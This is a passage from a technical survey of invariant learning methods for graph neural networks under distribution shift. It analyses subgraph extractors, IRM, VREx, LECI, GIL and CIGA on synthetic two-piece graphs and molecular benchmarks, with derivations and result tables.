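The number $q$ is a default probability of keeping an edge. With $q = 0.5$, GSAT adds no penalty for an edge it keeps half the time and a penalty of $0.69\lambda$ for an edge it always keeps. Training therefore favors always keeping an edge only if this lowers the classification loss by more than the penalty. GSAT doesn't have to keep the same fraction of edges in every graph, but the user still has to choose $q$ and $\lambda$.

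The penalty works best in the fully informative case. Once the network can recognize the house, the tree adds nothing about the label, so keeping its edges increases the penalty without improving the prediction. In the partially informative case, the tree does add information, and the network can lower its loss by keeping both pieces despite the penalty. Chen, Bian and colleagues conclude that methods of this type cannot handle partially informative shifts. Even in the fully informative case, the penalty could favour a shortcut that the network can recognize from fewer edges than it needs for the motif.

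### When the extractor has the pieces reversed

Recombination works only if the extractor is already close to right, as the two-piece graphs show. In the pooled training data, $G_c$ disagrees with the label 25% of the time and $G_s$ 15%. Suppose the extractor selects $G_s$ and leaves $G_c$ as the complement. Each new graph then takes $G_s$ and the label from graph $i$, and $G_c$ from a random graph $j$.

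$G_s$ still disagrees with the label 15% of the time. Graph $j$ has the same label as graph $i$ in half the cases, and $G_c$ is then wrong with probability 0.25. In the other half the labels are opposite, and $G_c$ is wrong with probability 0.75. Its new flip rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.5$$

The generated graphs therefore have flip rates $(0.5, 0.15)$, as Proposition 3.2 of Chen, Bian and colleagues states, so the true signal is gone and the shortcut is as strong as before. A correct extractor would have produced $(0.25, 0.5)$, which removes the shortcut and keeps the signal. The generated graphs also far outnumber the originals, because $n$ graphs give $n^2$ pairs. If a batch contains 32 original graphs and all 1,024 pairs, the overall flip rate of $G_c$ is 0.49. An extractor that is right on some graphs and wrong on others creates a further problem, because some pairs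 then contain two spurious subgraphs and no invariant one.

DIR's objective doesn't correct the mistake here. The best classifier that reads only $G_s$ has an expected loss of 0.61 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for the best one that reads only $G_c$. If the model treats the two classes symmetrically, its average risk is the same under every complement, so the variance term is zero for both extractors. The reversed extractor, which selects $G_s$, then has the lower objective because its mean risk is lower. On Spurious-Motif, by the same argument, the correct extractor has the lower objective, because the motif predicts the label perfectly and the base does not.

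An early mistake may also be hard to undo. Wu and colleagues found that DIR's selected subgraphs changed mainly early in training. By the middle, they were already very similar to the final ones, and later training mostly improved the classifier.

Chen, Bian and colleagues tested GREA, CAL and GSAT on three-class versions of the two-piece graphs. They excluded DIR because they regard GREA as a more sophisticated variant of it. They also included an extractor and classifier trained by ERM alone, which separates the effect of the architecture from that of recombination or a penalty. The column headings show how strongly each piece is correlated with the label:

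| Method | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.6 for $G_s$ | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.7 for $G_s$ | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.9 for $G_s$ | 0.7 for $G_c$, 0.9 for $G_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ordinary GNN | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| ERM with an extractor | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| GREA | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| CAL | 77.0 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| GSAT | 80.5 | 78.1 | 48.6 | 36.6 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

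When $G_c$ is the stronger signal, GREA beats the ordinary GNN by six to seven points, but the extractor trained by ERM does slightly better, so the architecture accounts for the whole gain and the swapping adds nothing. When $G_s$ is stronger, all the methods score more than 30 points below the oracle. CAL has the best score in the hardest setting, 3.5 points above the ordinary GNN, but both scores have standard deviations of almost four points.

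## Using environment labels, given or inferred

Recombination strengthened the shortcut in the two-piece graphs because pooled data do not show which piece is stable, but environment labels can. In the environments $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, $G_c$ disagrees with the class label 25% of the time in both, while $G_s$ disagrees 10% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. Methods that use environment labels look for such differences in the classifier's losses or in the extracted subgraphs. When the environments were not recorded, other methods try to infer them from the graphs, which is impossible without further assumptions.

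### Comparing risks across recorded environments

IRMv1, VREx and GroupDRO all work with an unmodified GNN. Each training batch contains graphs from several environments, and averaging the losses within environment $e$ gives an estimate of its risk $R^e$. IRMv1 adds its penalty on the derivative of each risk. VREx (variance risk extrapolation), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes differences between the risks, and GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the largest one:

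$$\text{VREx:} \;\; \min_f \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{GroupDRO:} \;\; \min_f \max_e R^e(f)$$

DIR has the same variance term as VREx but computes it over extracted complements instead of recorded environments.

On the two-piece graphs, we can work out which classifier each objective selects with unlimited data. The losses below are in bits, so a classifier that always gives both classes 50% has a loss of 1:

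| Objective | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ | Accuracy at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.99 | 10% |
| GroupDRO | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.69 | 10% |
| VREx, very large $\lambda$ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 75% |

GroupDRO still relies on the shortcut $G_s$, because even in the harder training environment ($\beta = 0.2$) $G_s$ is 80% accurate and $G_c$ is only 75% accurate. It would rely on $G_c$ if $\beta$ exceeded 0.25 in at least one training environment.

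VREx selects $G_c$ because the risk of any fixed classifier is linear in $\beta$, which only sets the share of graphs in which $G_s$ is wrong. If a classifier has equal risk at $\beta = 0.1$ and $0.2$, it therefore has the same risk at $\beta = 0.5$, where $G_s$ is wrong in half the graphs and only $G_c$ is informative. Such a classifier has a loss of at least 0.81 bits, and the only one that reaches this minimum predicts from $G_c$ with 75% confidence.

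This argument holds only if the correct classifier has the same risk in every environment, which is a stronger condition than a stable $P(Y \mid G_c)$. Suppose that every laboratory measures compounds with one functional group correctly 95% of the time and compounds with another group only 70% of the time. The correct classifier then has a higher risk in laboratories that test more compounds with the second group, so VREx penalizes it, whereas IRM does not.

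IRM can also choose a feature that generalizes worse than the one VREx would choose. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* constructs environments with two features that each have a stable relation to the label. Predicting from the first has a squared loss of 0.47 in every environment. Predicting from the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. If $\theta$ is negative in all training environments, IRM picks the second feature, which is almost useless when $\theta$ approaches $1/3$. VREx with a large penalty would prefer the first.

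### When the environments do not overlap

IRM can only compare how a feature relates to the label across environments that share values of that feature. Suppose each of three environments contains a different type of base, and 90% of trees carry houses, 90% of ladders carry cycles and 90% of wheels carry cranes. A single classifier that uses only the base is optimal in all three environments because no two of them share a base, so the base satisfies the IRM constraint. The classifier's risk is also equal across the environments, so the base satisfies VREx's criterion too.

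*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* cites an argument that IRM can only have an advantage over ERM where the environments overlap substantially. Environments defined by scaffold do not overlap, since each scaffold belongs to one environment. Environments defined by size range have the same problem if the network is flexible enough to treat each range differently. Colored MNIST meets the condition because both colours appear in both training environments.

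Benchmarks can also leave IRM little to compare when their training environments have similar spurious correlations. Gui and colleagues deliberately designed the concept splits of GOOD this way, because mixing different correlations would weaken the shortcut. The pairing rates between motif and base are all between 95% and 99%, so the shortcut is almost equally reliable in every training environment.

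### Too few environments, and test graphs far from all of them

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label shifts the average of every feature. The shift is the same in all environments for the invariant features but differs between environments for the $d_e$ spurious features. If the observed data are a linear function of these features and the representation is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training risk, so IRM selects it.

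For example, suppose there are two environments and two independent spurious features, each with variance 1. The features' averages for the positive class are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for the negative class. Each feature alone needs a different coefficient in each environment, so IRM would reject it. Their sum has an average of 3 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so the same coefficient is best in both and IRM accepts it. In a new environment where the averages are $-2$ and $-1$, the sum points to the wrong class.

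Each additional environment rules out one such combination. The GNN for ogbg-molhiv represents each molecule with 300 numbers. If 200 independent directions in that representation were spurious, IRM would need at least 201 environments, even in this linear setting.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that no such number of training environments is enough for nonlinear representations. They construct a representation that passes on only the invariant features for inputs close to a training environment, and all features for any other input. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal representation. With 100 spurious features, one version differs from the ideal on fewer than four training examples in a million, and its IRM penalty is correspondingly tiny. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, the resulting predictor matches ERM's on nearly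 every input. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time, apart from a small correction. The same results hold for VREx.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the penalty cannot exclude it, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network that behaves in two completely different ways may be hard to reach by training. The theorem still removes the guarantee in the cases that matter most for structural shift, because a covariate split by size or scaffold deliberately puts the test graphs outside the training environments.

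In some families of environments, invariance across the training environments does extend to the rest. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* proves that if the possible inputs are finite in number and all probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters (functions determined everywhere by their values on any small interval), almost any two training environments identify the invariant predictors of the whole family. The two-piece graphs are such a family. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments can be too few, because the relation may change direction just outside the range they cover. A practitioner cannot check which case applies to molecules from a future laboratory.

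### What the practical version of IRM lets through

IRMv1 can fail even on two-piece graphs with unlimited data. It only tests whether multiplying all scores by one number would reduce the risk, and some predictors pass this test while still using $G_s$. Take the environments $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$ with squared loss. Let $a$ be the score for the class that $G_c$ indicates when $G_s$ agrees with it, and $b$ the score for that class when $G_s$ disagrees. Setting the derivative to zero in both environments leaves two possibilities, $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$, and together they have four solutions:

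| $a$ | $b$ | What the predictor uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | $G_c$ only |
| 0.96 | 0.29 | both, mainly $G_c$ |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | both, with more confidence when they disagree |

The third solution has the lowest training loss, so IRMv1 with a very large penalty selects it. At $\beta = 0.9$ its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the predictor that uses only $G_c$. Because $a$ and $b$ are both positive, it still predicts the same classes as the $G_c$-only predictor, so its confidence is worse but its accuracy is unchanged. Adding training environments doesn't help if their average $\beta$ stays below about 0.28. Solving the same equations for other values of $\alpha$ shows that the extra solutions vanish once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.146, so they do not arise in the original example with $\alpha = 0.25$. The failure therefore occurs when $G_c$ is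 a strong predictor, where ERM already does fairly well.

With neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST that matches this case, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original version, IRMv1 was clearly better than ERM across random hyperparameters. But when *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* chose a model by its training objective, as someone without test data would have to, the model's test loss was worse than that of a predictor that always outputs zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's hyperparameters using the test environment, so their 66.9% test accuracy relied on data that a practitioner would not have.

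$\lambda$ is harder to choose when data are limited. With true environments $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$, exact invariance selects $G_c$. If sampling error shifts the rates slightly, to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$, only the predictor that outputs zero is exactly invariant. Errors of 0.005 are typical for environments of about 7,500 graphs. The DrugOOD subset described earlier averages 72 molecules per assay, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 on a rate of 0.25. With errors that large, a penalty strong enough to remove the shortcut may also remove the signal.

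### Different environments matter more than many

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use $\gamma$ to measure how much the environments differ. It is roughly the largest gap between environments in the average of a spurious feature, given the invariant features. In a linear model where the label shifts the spurious features and the environments vary in every spurious direction, the total number of training examples needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, and adding environments with the same gap does not reduce it. If $\gamma$ is zero, the invariant features may not be identifiable even with unlimited data.

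Environment labels allow a simple diagnostic, which is to compute each feature's correlation with the class label in every environment, take the range across environments, and report the median range over all features. In the two-piece example, the correlation of $G_s$ with the class label is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, a range of 0.2, while $G_c$ has a range of zero. The diagnostic needs large environments. If all 1,324 assays had 72 molecules, a feature unrelated to the class label would have a range of about 0.8 by chance.

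Zhou and colleagues' main result is that an invariant part can be identifiable and still take too long to find. In their construction, the label depends on a hidden combination of a few features out of many, and another feature is a shortcut whose strength differs between environments. The construction needs only two environments. An exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from polynomially many examples, but takes exponential time. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that some data sources with such a hidden combination can be sampled quickly and searched exhaustively with success, but have no fast recovery algorithm. If this is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the combination, even approximately. Known results about finding hidden cliques in random graphs motivate the hypothesis, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows directly from them.

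The theorem is a worst-case result about feature vectors, not subgraphs. The shortcut in the construction is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. Finding the predictive combination among the other features is hard, and would remain hard if the shortcut were deleted. The result is a warning that enough varied environments do not guarantee a practical algorithm, but it does not explain why IRM fails on any particular dataset.

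### LECI: hiding the environment and the label

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use environment labels to train the extractor directly. Their method, LECI, samples edges in much the same way as GSAT and adds two adversaries to the usual classifier. One is a network that tries to predict the environment from the extracted subgraph $\hat{G}_c$. The other tries to predict the label from the remainder $\hat{G}_s$. The extractor learns to make both fail:

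$$\min_{\text{extractor, classifier}} \; \max_{\text{adversaries}} \;\; \mathcal{L}_{inv} - \lambda_E \mathcal{L}_E - \lambda_L \mathcal{L}_L$$

$\mathcal{L}_{inv}$ is the classifier's loss on $\hat{G}_c$, and $\mathcal{L}_E$ and $\mathcal{L}_L$ are the losses of the environment and label adversaries. In practice, each adversary minimizes its own loss, and the extractor receives the adversary's gradient with the sign reversed. Once an adversary is as good as it can be, its loss measures how much information the subgraph contains, because

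$$I(E; \hat{G}_c) = H(E) - \mathcal{L}_E$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H(E)$ is a constant. Raising the adversary's loss thus removes information about the environment. This only works with a well-trained adversary, so LECI applies little or no pressure on the extractor early in training.

The environment adversary keeps parts of the tree out of $\hat{G}_c$, where they could reveal the environment, and the label adversary keeps parts of the house out of $\hat{G}_s$, where they could reveal the label. Either adversary alone has a trivial solution, since an empty $\hat{G}_c$ would satisfy the first and the complete graph would satisfy the second. Gui, Liu and colleagues prove that under covariate shift only the true $G_c$ satisfies both. In the fully and partially informative cases, $G_s$ carries information about the label, so the remainder cannot be independent of it. By the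 theorem, LECI should then first require that the extractor hide the environment, and among all extractors that do, choose the one whose remainder reveals least about the label.

The scores below come from their experiments, with three runs each. The Motif rows show accuracy, and the other rows show ROC-AUC. CFP-Motif is their variant of GOOD-Motif that uses an unfamiliar type of random graph as the base in the test set. In its two informative versions, the motif or the label determines the size of the base with probability 0.9.

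| Dataset | ERM | IRM | VREx | LECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, base | 60.9 | 64.9 | 61.6 | 84.6 |
| GOOD-Motif, size | 56.6 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 71.4 |
| CFP-Motif, covariate | 57.6 | 58.1 | 48.8 | 83.2 |
| CFP-Motif, fully informative | 37.2 | 44.3 | 34.8 | 77.7 |
| CFP-Motif, partially informative | 62.5 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 69.4 |
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold | 70.4 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| GOOD-HIV, size | 57.3 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 65.4 |
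| DrugOOD, assay | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 73.5 |

The design of GOOD-Motif's base split explains LECI's large gain there. Each training environment has its own base, which is unrelated to the label. A predictor that uses only the motif is therefore optimal for both ERM and IRM, and the risk penalties have no shortcut to remove. The base does reveal the environment, so LECI's adversary can still act on it. ERM's 60.9% is low compared with the 68.7% in the original benchmark, but LECI would be well ahead of that score too. In the partially informative case, LECI leads IRM by about one point, with standard deviations of 7.5 and 10.4, so there is no evidence of a difference.

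On the size split of GOOD-Motif, some of LECI's gain over ERM comes from its architecture. The extractor and classifier without either adversary scored 65.2%, which is 8.5 points above ERM, while full LECI scored 14.8 points above ERM. Adding only the label adversary lowered the score to 53.6%, and adding only the environment adversary lowered it to 38.7%, close to guessing. Using one adversary may therefore be worse than using neither. Gui, Liu and colleagues also used weaker adversarial pressure on the real datasets, because the adversaries were harder to train there.

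### What LECI has to assume

Hiding the environment is right only if $G_c$ is equally common in every environment, which is often not the case across assays. A laboratory working on one enzyme may test mostly compounds with a functional group known to block it, so the group indicates which assay a compound came from. The environment adversary would then push the extractor to discard the group, even though it causes the label. This may partly explain why LECI gains only 1.3 points over ERM on the assay split, but the experiments do not test this.

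LECI also assumes that every part of $G_s$ contains information about the environment, which is false for the two-piece graphs. A grid appears in half of all graphs whatever $\beta$ is, so $G_s$ alone contains no information about the environment. The two pieces together do, because they agree in 70% of graphs at $\beta = 0.1$ and 65% at $\beta = 0.2$. The environment adversary therefore rules out extracting both pieces but allows either one alone. The label adversary then favours extracting $G_s$ and leaving $G_c$ behind, because $G_s$ contains 0.39 bits of information about the label and $G_c$ contains 0.19. LECI's criteria therefore select the spurious piece in the same environments where VREx selects the right one. An environment adversary given the label as well as the subgraph could detect the difference, because the relation between $G_s$ and the label changes across environments.

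*A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (Sui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem that affects all the methods above. Some features do not cause the label but happen to behave the same way in every training environment. For example, all the laboratories in a dataset might buy compounds from one supplier that attaches the same side chain to its most promising products. Comparing these laboratories cannot show that the side chain is spurious. Sui, Liu and colleagues also require the extracted subgraphs of a class to follow the same graphon in every environment, because they expect only causal parts to share a structure within a class. However, the side chain would also meet this requirement.

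### Inferring the environments

Most graph datasets lack recorded environments, and some methods therefore create their own. GIL (graph invariant learning), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, alternates between dividing the graphs and grouping them:

1. An extractor scores edges with the same product of node vectors as DIR and keeps a fixed percentage as $\hat{G}_c$.
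2. Another GNN turns each remainder $\hat{G}_s$ into a vector.
3. The k-means algorithm sorts these vectors into two to four clusters, which serve as environments.
4. The extractor and classifier minimize the average risk plus a penalty on differences between the environments:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[R^e\big] + \lambda \, \mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta R^e)\big)$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta R^e$ contains the derivatives of the risk in environment $e$ with respect to all the network's parameters $\theta$. If these vectors are the same in every environment, a gradient step on any environment's risk would change the network in the same direction. A classifier that is optimal in every environment has derivatives of zero, so it incurs no penalty for differences between these vectors. VREx compares the risks themselves, so it still penalizes this classifier if its risks differ.

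The clustering is meant to identify environments from the spurious parts, which vary with the environment. But if k-means worked perfectly on Spurious-Motif, it would produce one cluster for each base (tree, ladder and wheel), as in Li, Zhang and colleagues' illustration of the method. These clusters are environments without overlap, in which a classifier that uses only the base counts as invariant. The best such classifier is optimal in each cluster, so the derivatives of its risk, and therefore the penalty, are zero. Useful clusters would have to mix the bases in different proportions.

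GIL's clusters also depend on its extractor. If the extractor swaps the invariant and variant subgraphs, GIL clusters the graphs by motif and treats the motif as the environment. GIL's theorem shows that the optimal extractor leads to the predictor with the best worst-environment performance, but it assumes that this extractor has already been found. It also assumes that the invariant and variant subgraphs are independent, which is not true of training data that contains a shortcut.

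*Learning Substructure Invariance for Out-of-Distribution Molecular Representations* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) introduces MoleOOD, which treats the environment as a hidden variable. MoleOOD estimates the environment by variational inference, a method for approximating the distribution of an unobserved variable. A network assigns each molecule a probability of belonging to each environment, and training favours assignments that help explain the labels. A molecule encoder then learns to rely on substructures whose relation to the label is stable across the inferred environments.

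However, a grouping can explain the labels well and still be the wrong one. Splitting the pooled two-piece data by whether $G_s$ matches the label makes $G_c$ look invariant, because $G_s$ is always right in one group and always wrong in the other, while $G_c$ is wrong 25% of the time in both. Splitting by whether $G_c$ matches the label makes $G_s$ look invariant instead.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the invariant piece

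Chen, Bian and colleagues turned this ambiguity into a proof. Suppose that each graph contains piece A, which is a house or a cycle, and piece B, which is a grid or a hexagon. Consider two possible histories of the same dataset, each with two laboratories of equal size:

| | A wrong, laboratory 1 | A wrong, laboratory 2 | B wrong, laboratory 1 | B wrong, laboratory 2 | Invariant piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
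| First history | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | A |
| Second history | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | B |

In the notation used so far, both histories have the environments $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$, but $G_c$ is A in the first history and B in the second. If we know which laboratory each graph came from, we can tell the histories apart by comparing error rates between laboratories. Without that information, both datasets become $(0.2, 0.2)$. For a given label, both histories then have both pieces right in 64% of graphs, only A right in 16%, only B right in 16%, and neither right in 4%. The figures match because, in each history, one piece has a constant error rate of 20% and the other averages 20%.

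A learning algorithm that receives only graphs and labels therefore receives data from the same distribution in both histories. Selecting A is wrong in the second history, and selecting B is wrong in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, since an algorithm that selects A with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $p$ in one history and $1 - p$ in the other. More data, a larger network or a better clustering method cannot change this.

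Chen, Bian and colleagues respond with two assumptions. **Variation sufficiency** is the earlier condition that, for every spurious subgraph, $P(Y \mid G_s)$ differs between at least two training environments. **Variation consistency** requires the same piece to be the better predictor of the label in all training environments. Their formula, $H(C \mid Y) \ne H(S \mid Y)$ in each environment, only rules out ties, but they explain that the direction of the inequality must also be the same in every environment. This excludes the example above, where the unstable piece is the better predictor in one laboratory and the worse one in the other.

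Chen, Bian and colleagues, who build their method GALA on these assumptions, show that if either assumption fails, no algorithm can learn the invariance in all two-piece graphs. Even together, the assumptions are not enough to identify $G_c$. In the running example's pooled data, A is wrong 25% of the time and B 15%. A may have been wrong 25% of the time in both laboratories, and B 10% and 20% of the time. Or B may have been wrong 15% of the time in both, and A 20% and 30%. Both assumptions hold in either case, because the unstable piece varies and B is the better predictor in both laboratories. The pooled data are again identical, but the invariant piece is A in the first case and B in the second. Identifying $G_c$ therefore also requires knowing whether the better predictor is the invariant or the spurious piece. The proof for GALA has an additional condition on how the method divides the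 training graphs.

### How inference methods did on two-piece graphs

In the three-class experiments on two-piece graphs, GIL averaged 64.5% accuracy over the four settings, compared with 61.8% for an ordinary GNN trained by ERM and 43.3% for MoleOOD. An extractor and classifier trained by ERM alone averaged 64.6%, so the inferred environments added nothing on average. In the two settings where $G_s$ was the stronger signal, GIL scored 51.8% and 40.1%, and the extractor trained by ERM scored 53.4% and 38.3%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

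MoleOOD's result is harder to interpret. It scored 49.9% even in the easiest setting, where the ordinary GNN reached 77.3%. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that it failed to infer reliable environments. But poor environments alone need not reduce accuracy this much, since GIL still scored 83.5% even though its environments apparently didn't help either. Chen, Bian and colleagues also tried four penalty weights for MoleOOD, which made little difference, so the cause may be something else in its design or training.

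IRM and VREx averaged 61.4% and 60.9% in the same experiments, about the same as ERM. Each training set came from a single pair of correlation strengths, so there were no true environment labels, and the scores do not measure how well IRM and VREx work with recorded environments.

Besides the training data, all the methods had a validation set in which the spurious correlation was weaker than in the training graphs. A model that relies on $G_s$ loses accuracy on this set, so using it to choose models can reveal which piece is unstable. Success in these experiments would therefore not contradict the impossibility proof.

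### Whether real data could show that the assumptions hold

Without environment labels, no test of the training data can confirm variation sufficiency. A pool of $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$ has the same distribution as a single environment with $(0.2, 0.2)$, in which nothing varies. Variation consistency cannot be tested either, because that requires knowing the error rates in each environment.

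Environment labels make a partial test possible. If each molecule's assay is recorded, the earlier check on node count can be repeated for other suspect features, such as a common side chain. But variation sufficiency must hold for every spurious subgraph, including those nobody thought to test, and with 72 molecules per assay, only large differences would be distinguishable from sampling error. For variation consistency, Chen, Bian and colleagues argue from chemistry that the way researchers collect data makes it unlikely that a functional group and a scaffold would swap places as the better predictor. This is plausible within one research programme but less convincing across assays with different target proteins.

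Gui, Liu and colleagues argue that environment labels are often easy to get, because simple calculations can group molecules by scaffold or size. Such groups are less informative than a recorded assay. A graph's size can be calculated from the graph itself, so a size label adds no information to the pooled graphs, and the two histories would remain indistinguishable. The grouping contributes the researcher's judgement that size is spurious. LECI can make good use of that judgement if it is right, but if size does affect the label, LECI is trained to remove one of the label's causes.

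A laboratory or assay identifier can record something about a graph's origin that the graph does not contain. Keeping these identifiers is much easier than justifying the assumptions needed to replace them. Without them, a designer has to decide in advance whether the invariant or the spurious part of the graph predicts the label better.

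## Extracting the subgraph that graphs of one class share

Chen and colleagues introduced CIGA (causality inspired invariant graph learning) in 2022. It assumes that the invariant part of a graph predicts the label better than the rest does. Its extractor learns to select the part that graphs with the same label share, without using environment labels or recombining graphs.

### Similarity within a class

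In Spurious-Motif, two graphs with the label "house" always share the house motif. They also share a base with probability $0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.815$ at $b = 0.9$, and with probability 0.44 at $b = 0.6$. The motif is the more reliable common element, but the difference shrinks as the base becomes more strongly correlated with the label.

Chen and colleagues start from an objective that nobody can compute without environment labels:

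$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \perp E, \;\; \hat{G}_c = g(G)$$

Here $g$ is the extractor, $f_c$ is the classifier and $\perp$ means "independent of". The extracted subgraph should contain as much information about the label as possible and none about the environment.

They replace the constraint with a property of the true $G_c$. Two graphs with the same hidden cause $C$ but different environments should have similar invariant subgraphs, while their spurious subgraphs may differ. If two graphs have different causes but the same environment, their extracted subgraphs would look more alike if the extractor included spurious parts. The true $G_c$ therefore maximizes the similarity between subgraphs in the same-cause pair and minimizes it in the different-cause pair.

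Since $C$ is hidden, the label takes its place. Chen and colleagues also drop the requirement of dissimilarity, because a classifier cannot predict the label if subgraphs from different classes look the same. The result is CIGAv1:

$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c| \le s_c} I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y)$$

$\tilde{G}_c$ is the subgraph extracted from another training graph with the same label, and $s_c$ is the size of $G_c$. This size must be known and the same for all graphs. Without the size limit, the whole graph would be a solution.

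Taken literally, the conditional information in this formula is always zero, because if two graphs are drawn independently from one class, one provides no information about the other beyond their class, whatever the extractor selects. CIGA's training loss avoids this problem by comparing pairs from the same class with pairs from different classes.

### Making the remainder predictive

The size of $G_c$ is usually unknown and may vary. CIGAv2 replaces the size limit with a condition on the remainder $\hat{G}_s = G - \hat{G}_c$:

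$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) + I(\hat{G}_s; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{G}_c \in \arg\max I(\hat{G}_c; \tilde{G}_c \mid Y), \;\; I(\hat{G}_s; Y) \le I(\hat{G}_c; Y)$$

If the extractor selects the house and part of the tree, the extra branches don't improve the prediction, because the house already determines it. But removing those branches from the remainder can make the remainder less predictive. Rewarding a predictive remainder therefore pushes the extractor toward excluding the tree from its selection. The inequality prevents it from excluding the house as well.

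### One training batch

CIGA's extractor scores edges with the same product of node vectors as DIR and keeps a fixed share of them. For a batch of $N$ graphs, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} R_c^j \; + \; \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{con} \; + \; \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{j} R_s^j \cdot \mathbb{1}\big(R_c^j \le R_s^j\big)$$

where $R_c^j$ and $R_s^j$ are the classification losses for graph $j$ based on the extracted subgraph and on the remainder. The contrastive loss is

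$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = -\,\mathbb{E} \, \log \frac{e^{\phi(h, \tilde{h})}}{e^{\phi(h, \tilde{h})} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\phi(h, h_i)}}$$

The vectors $h$ and $\tilde{h}$ represent subgraphs extracted from two graphs of the same class, and the vectors $h_i$ come from $M$ graphs of other classes. The function $\phi$ is cosine similarity, which ranges from $-1$ to 1. CIGAv1 uses only the first two terms of the training loss.

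Take a batch of 32 Spurious-Motif graphs, of which 11 contain houses, 11 cycles and 10 cranes:

1. The extractor keeps the top quarter of the edges in each graph.
2. The classifier predicts a label from each extracted subgraph, which gives the losses $R_c^j$.
3. CIGA compares each house graph's vector with that of another house graph and those of the 21 graphs from other classes. If all the vectors are identical, the contrastive loss is $\ln 22 \approx 3.09$. If same-class vectors coincide and the three classes lie 120 degrees apart, it is about 1.74.
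4. A separate output layer predicts the label from the other three quarters of the edges. If a graph's loss is 0.3 from the extracted part and 0.8 from the remainder, the 0.8 counts, and training tries to make the remainder more predictive. If the remainder's loss is only 0.2, the indicator is zero and the pressure stops.
5. One gradient step updates the extractor and the classifier together.

In one formula in the paper's appendix, the inequality in the indicator is reversed. That version would encourage a predictive remainder exactly when the remainder is already more predictive than the extracted part, which is contrary to the constraint.

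The implementation also leaks information, as GREA's does. By default, the classifier receives node vectors that the extractor's GNN computed on the complete graph, so the vectors of a house can contain information about the attached tree. Chen and colleagues found that this made it easy to overfit to the colours on a graph version of Colored MNIST, so they gave the classifier the original node features instead.

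CIGA trains more slowly than ERM but faster than DIR. On one molecular dataset, an epoch took 40 seconds for CIGAv1, 46 for CIGAv2 and 107 for DIR. The user also has to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the share of edges. Chen and colleagues used validation scores to choose the share from ten values between 0.1 and 0.9, except on Spurious-Motif, where they copied DIR's 0.25. They used the same share for CIGAv2, even though its objective has no size limit.

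### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers both the fully informative and the partially informative case. Chen and colleagues list CIGA as the only method in their comparison with a guarantee for both cases and no need for environment labels. The guarantee has four conditions:

- The functions that generate $G_c$ from $C$ and $G$ from its two parts are invertible, so that the complete graph reveals the parts and $G_c$ reveals $C$.
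- Every training environment contributes the same number of graphs.
- $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$, meaning that the invariant part varies no more within a class than the spurious part does.
- For CIGAv1 only, every $G_c$ has the same known size $s_c$.

Every solution to either objective then gives a predictor with the lowest possible worst-environment risk.

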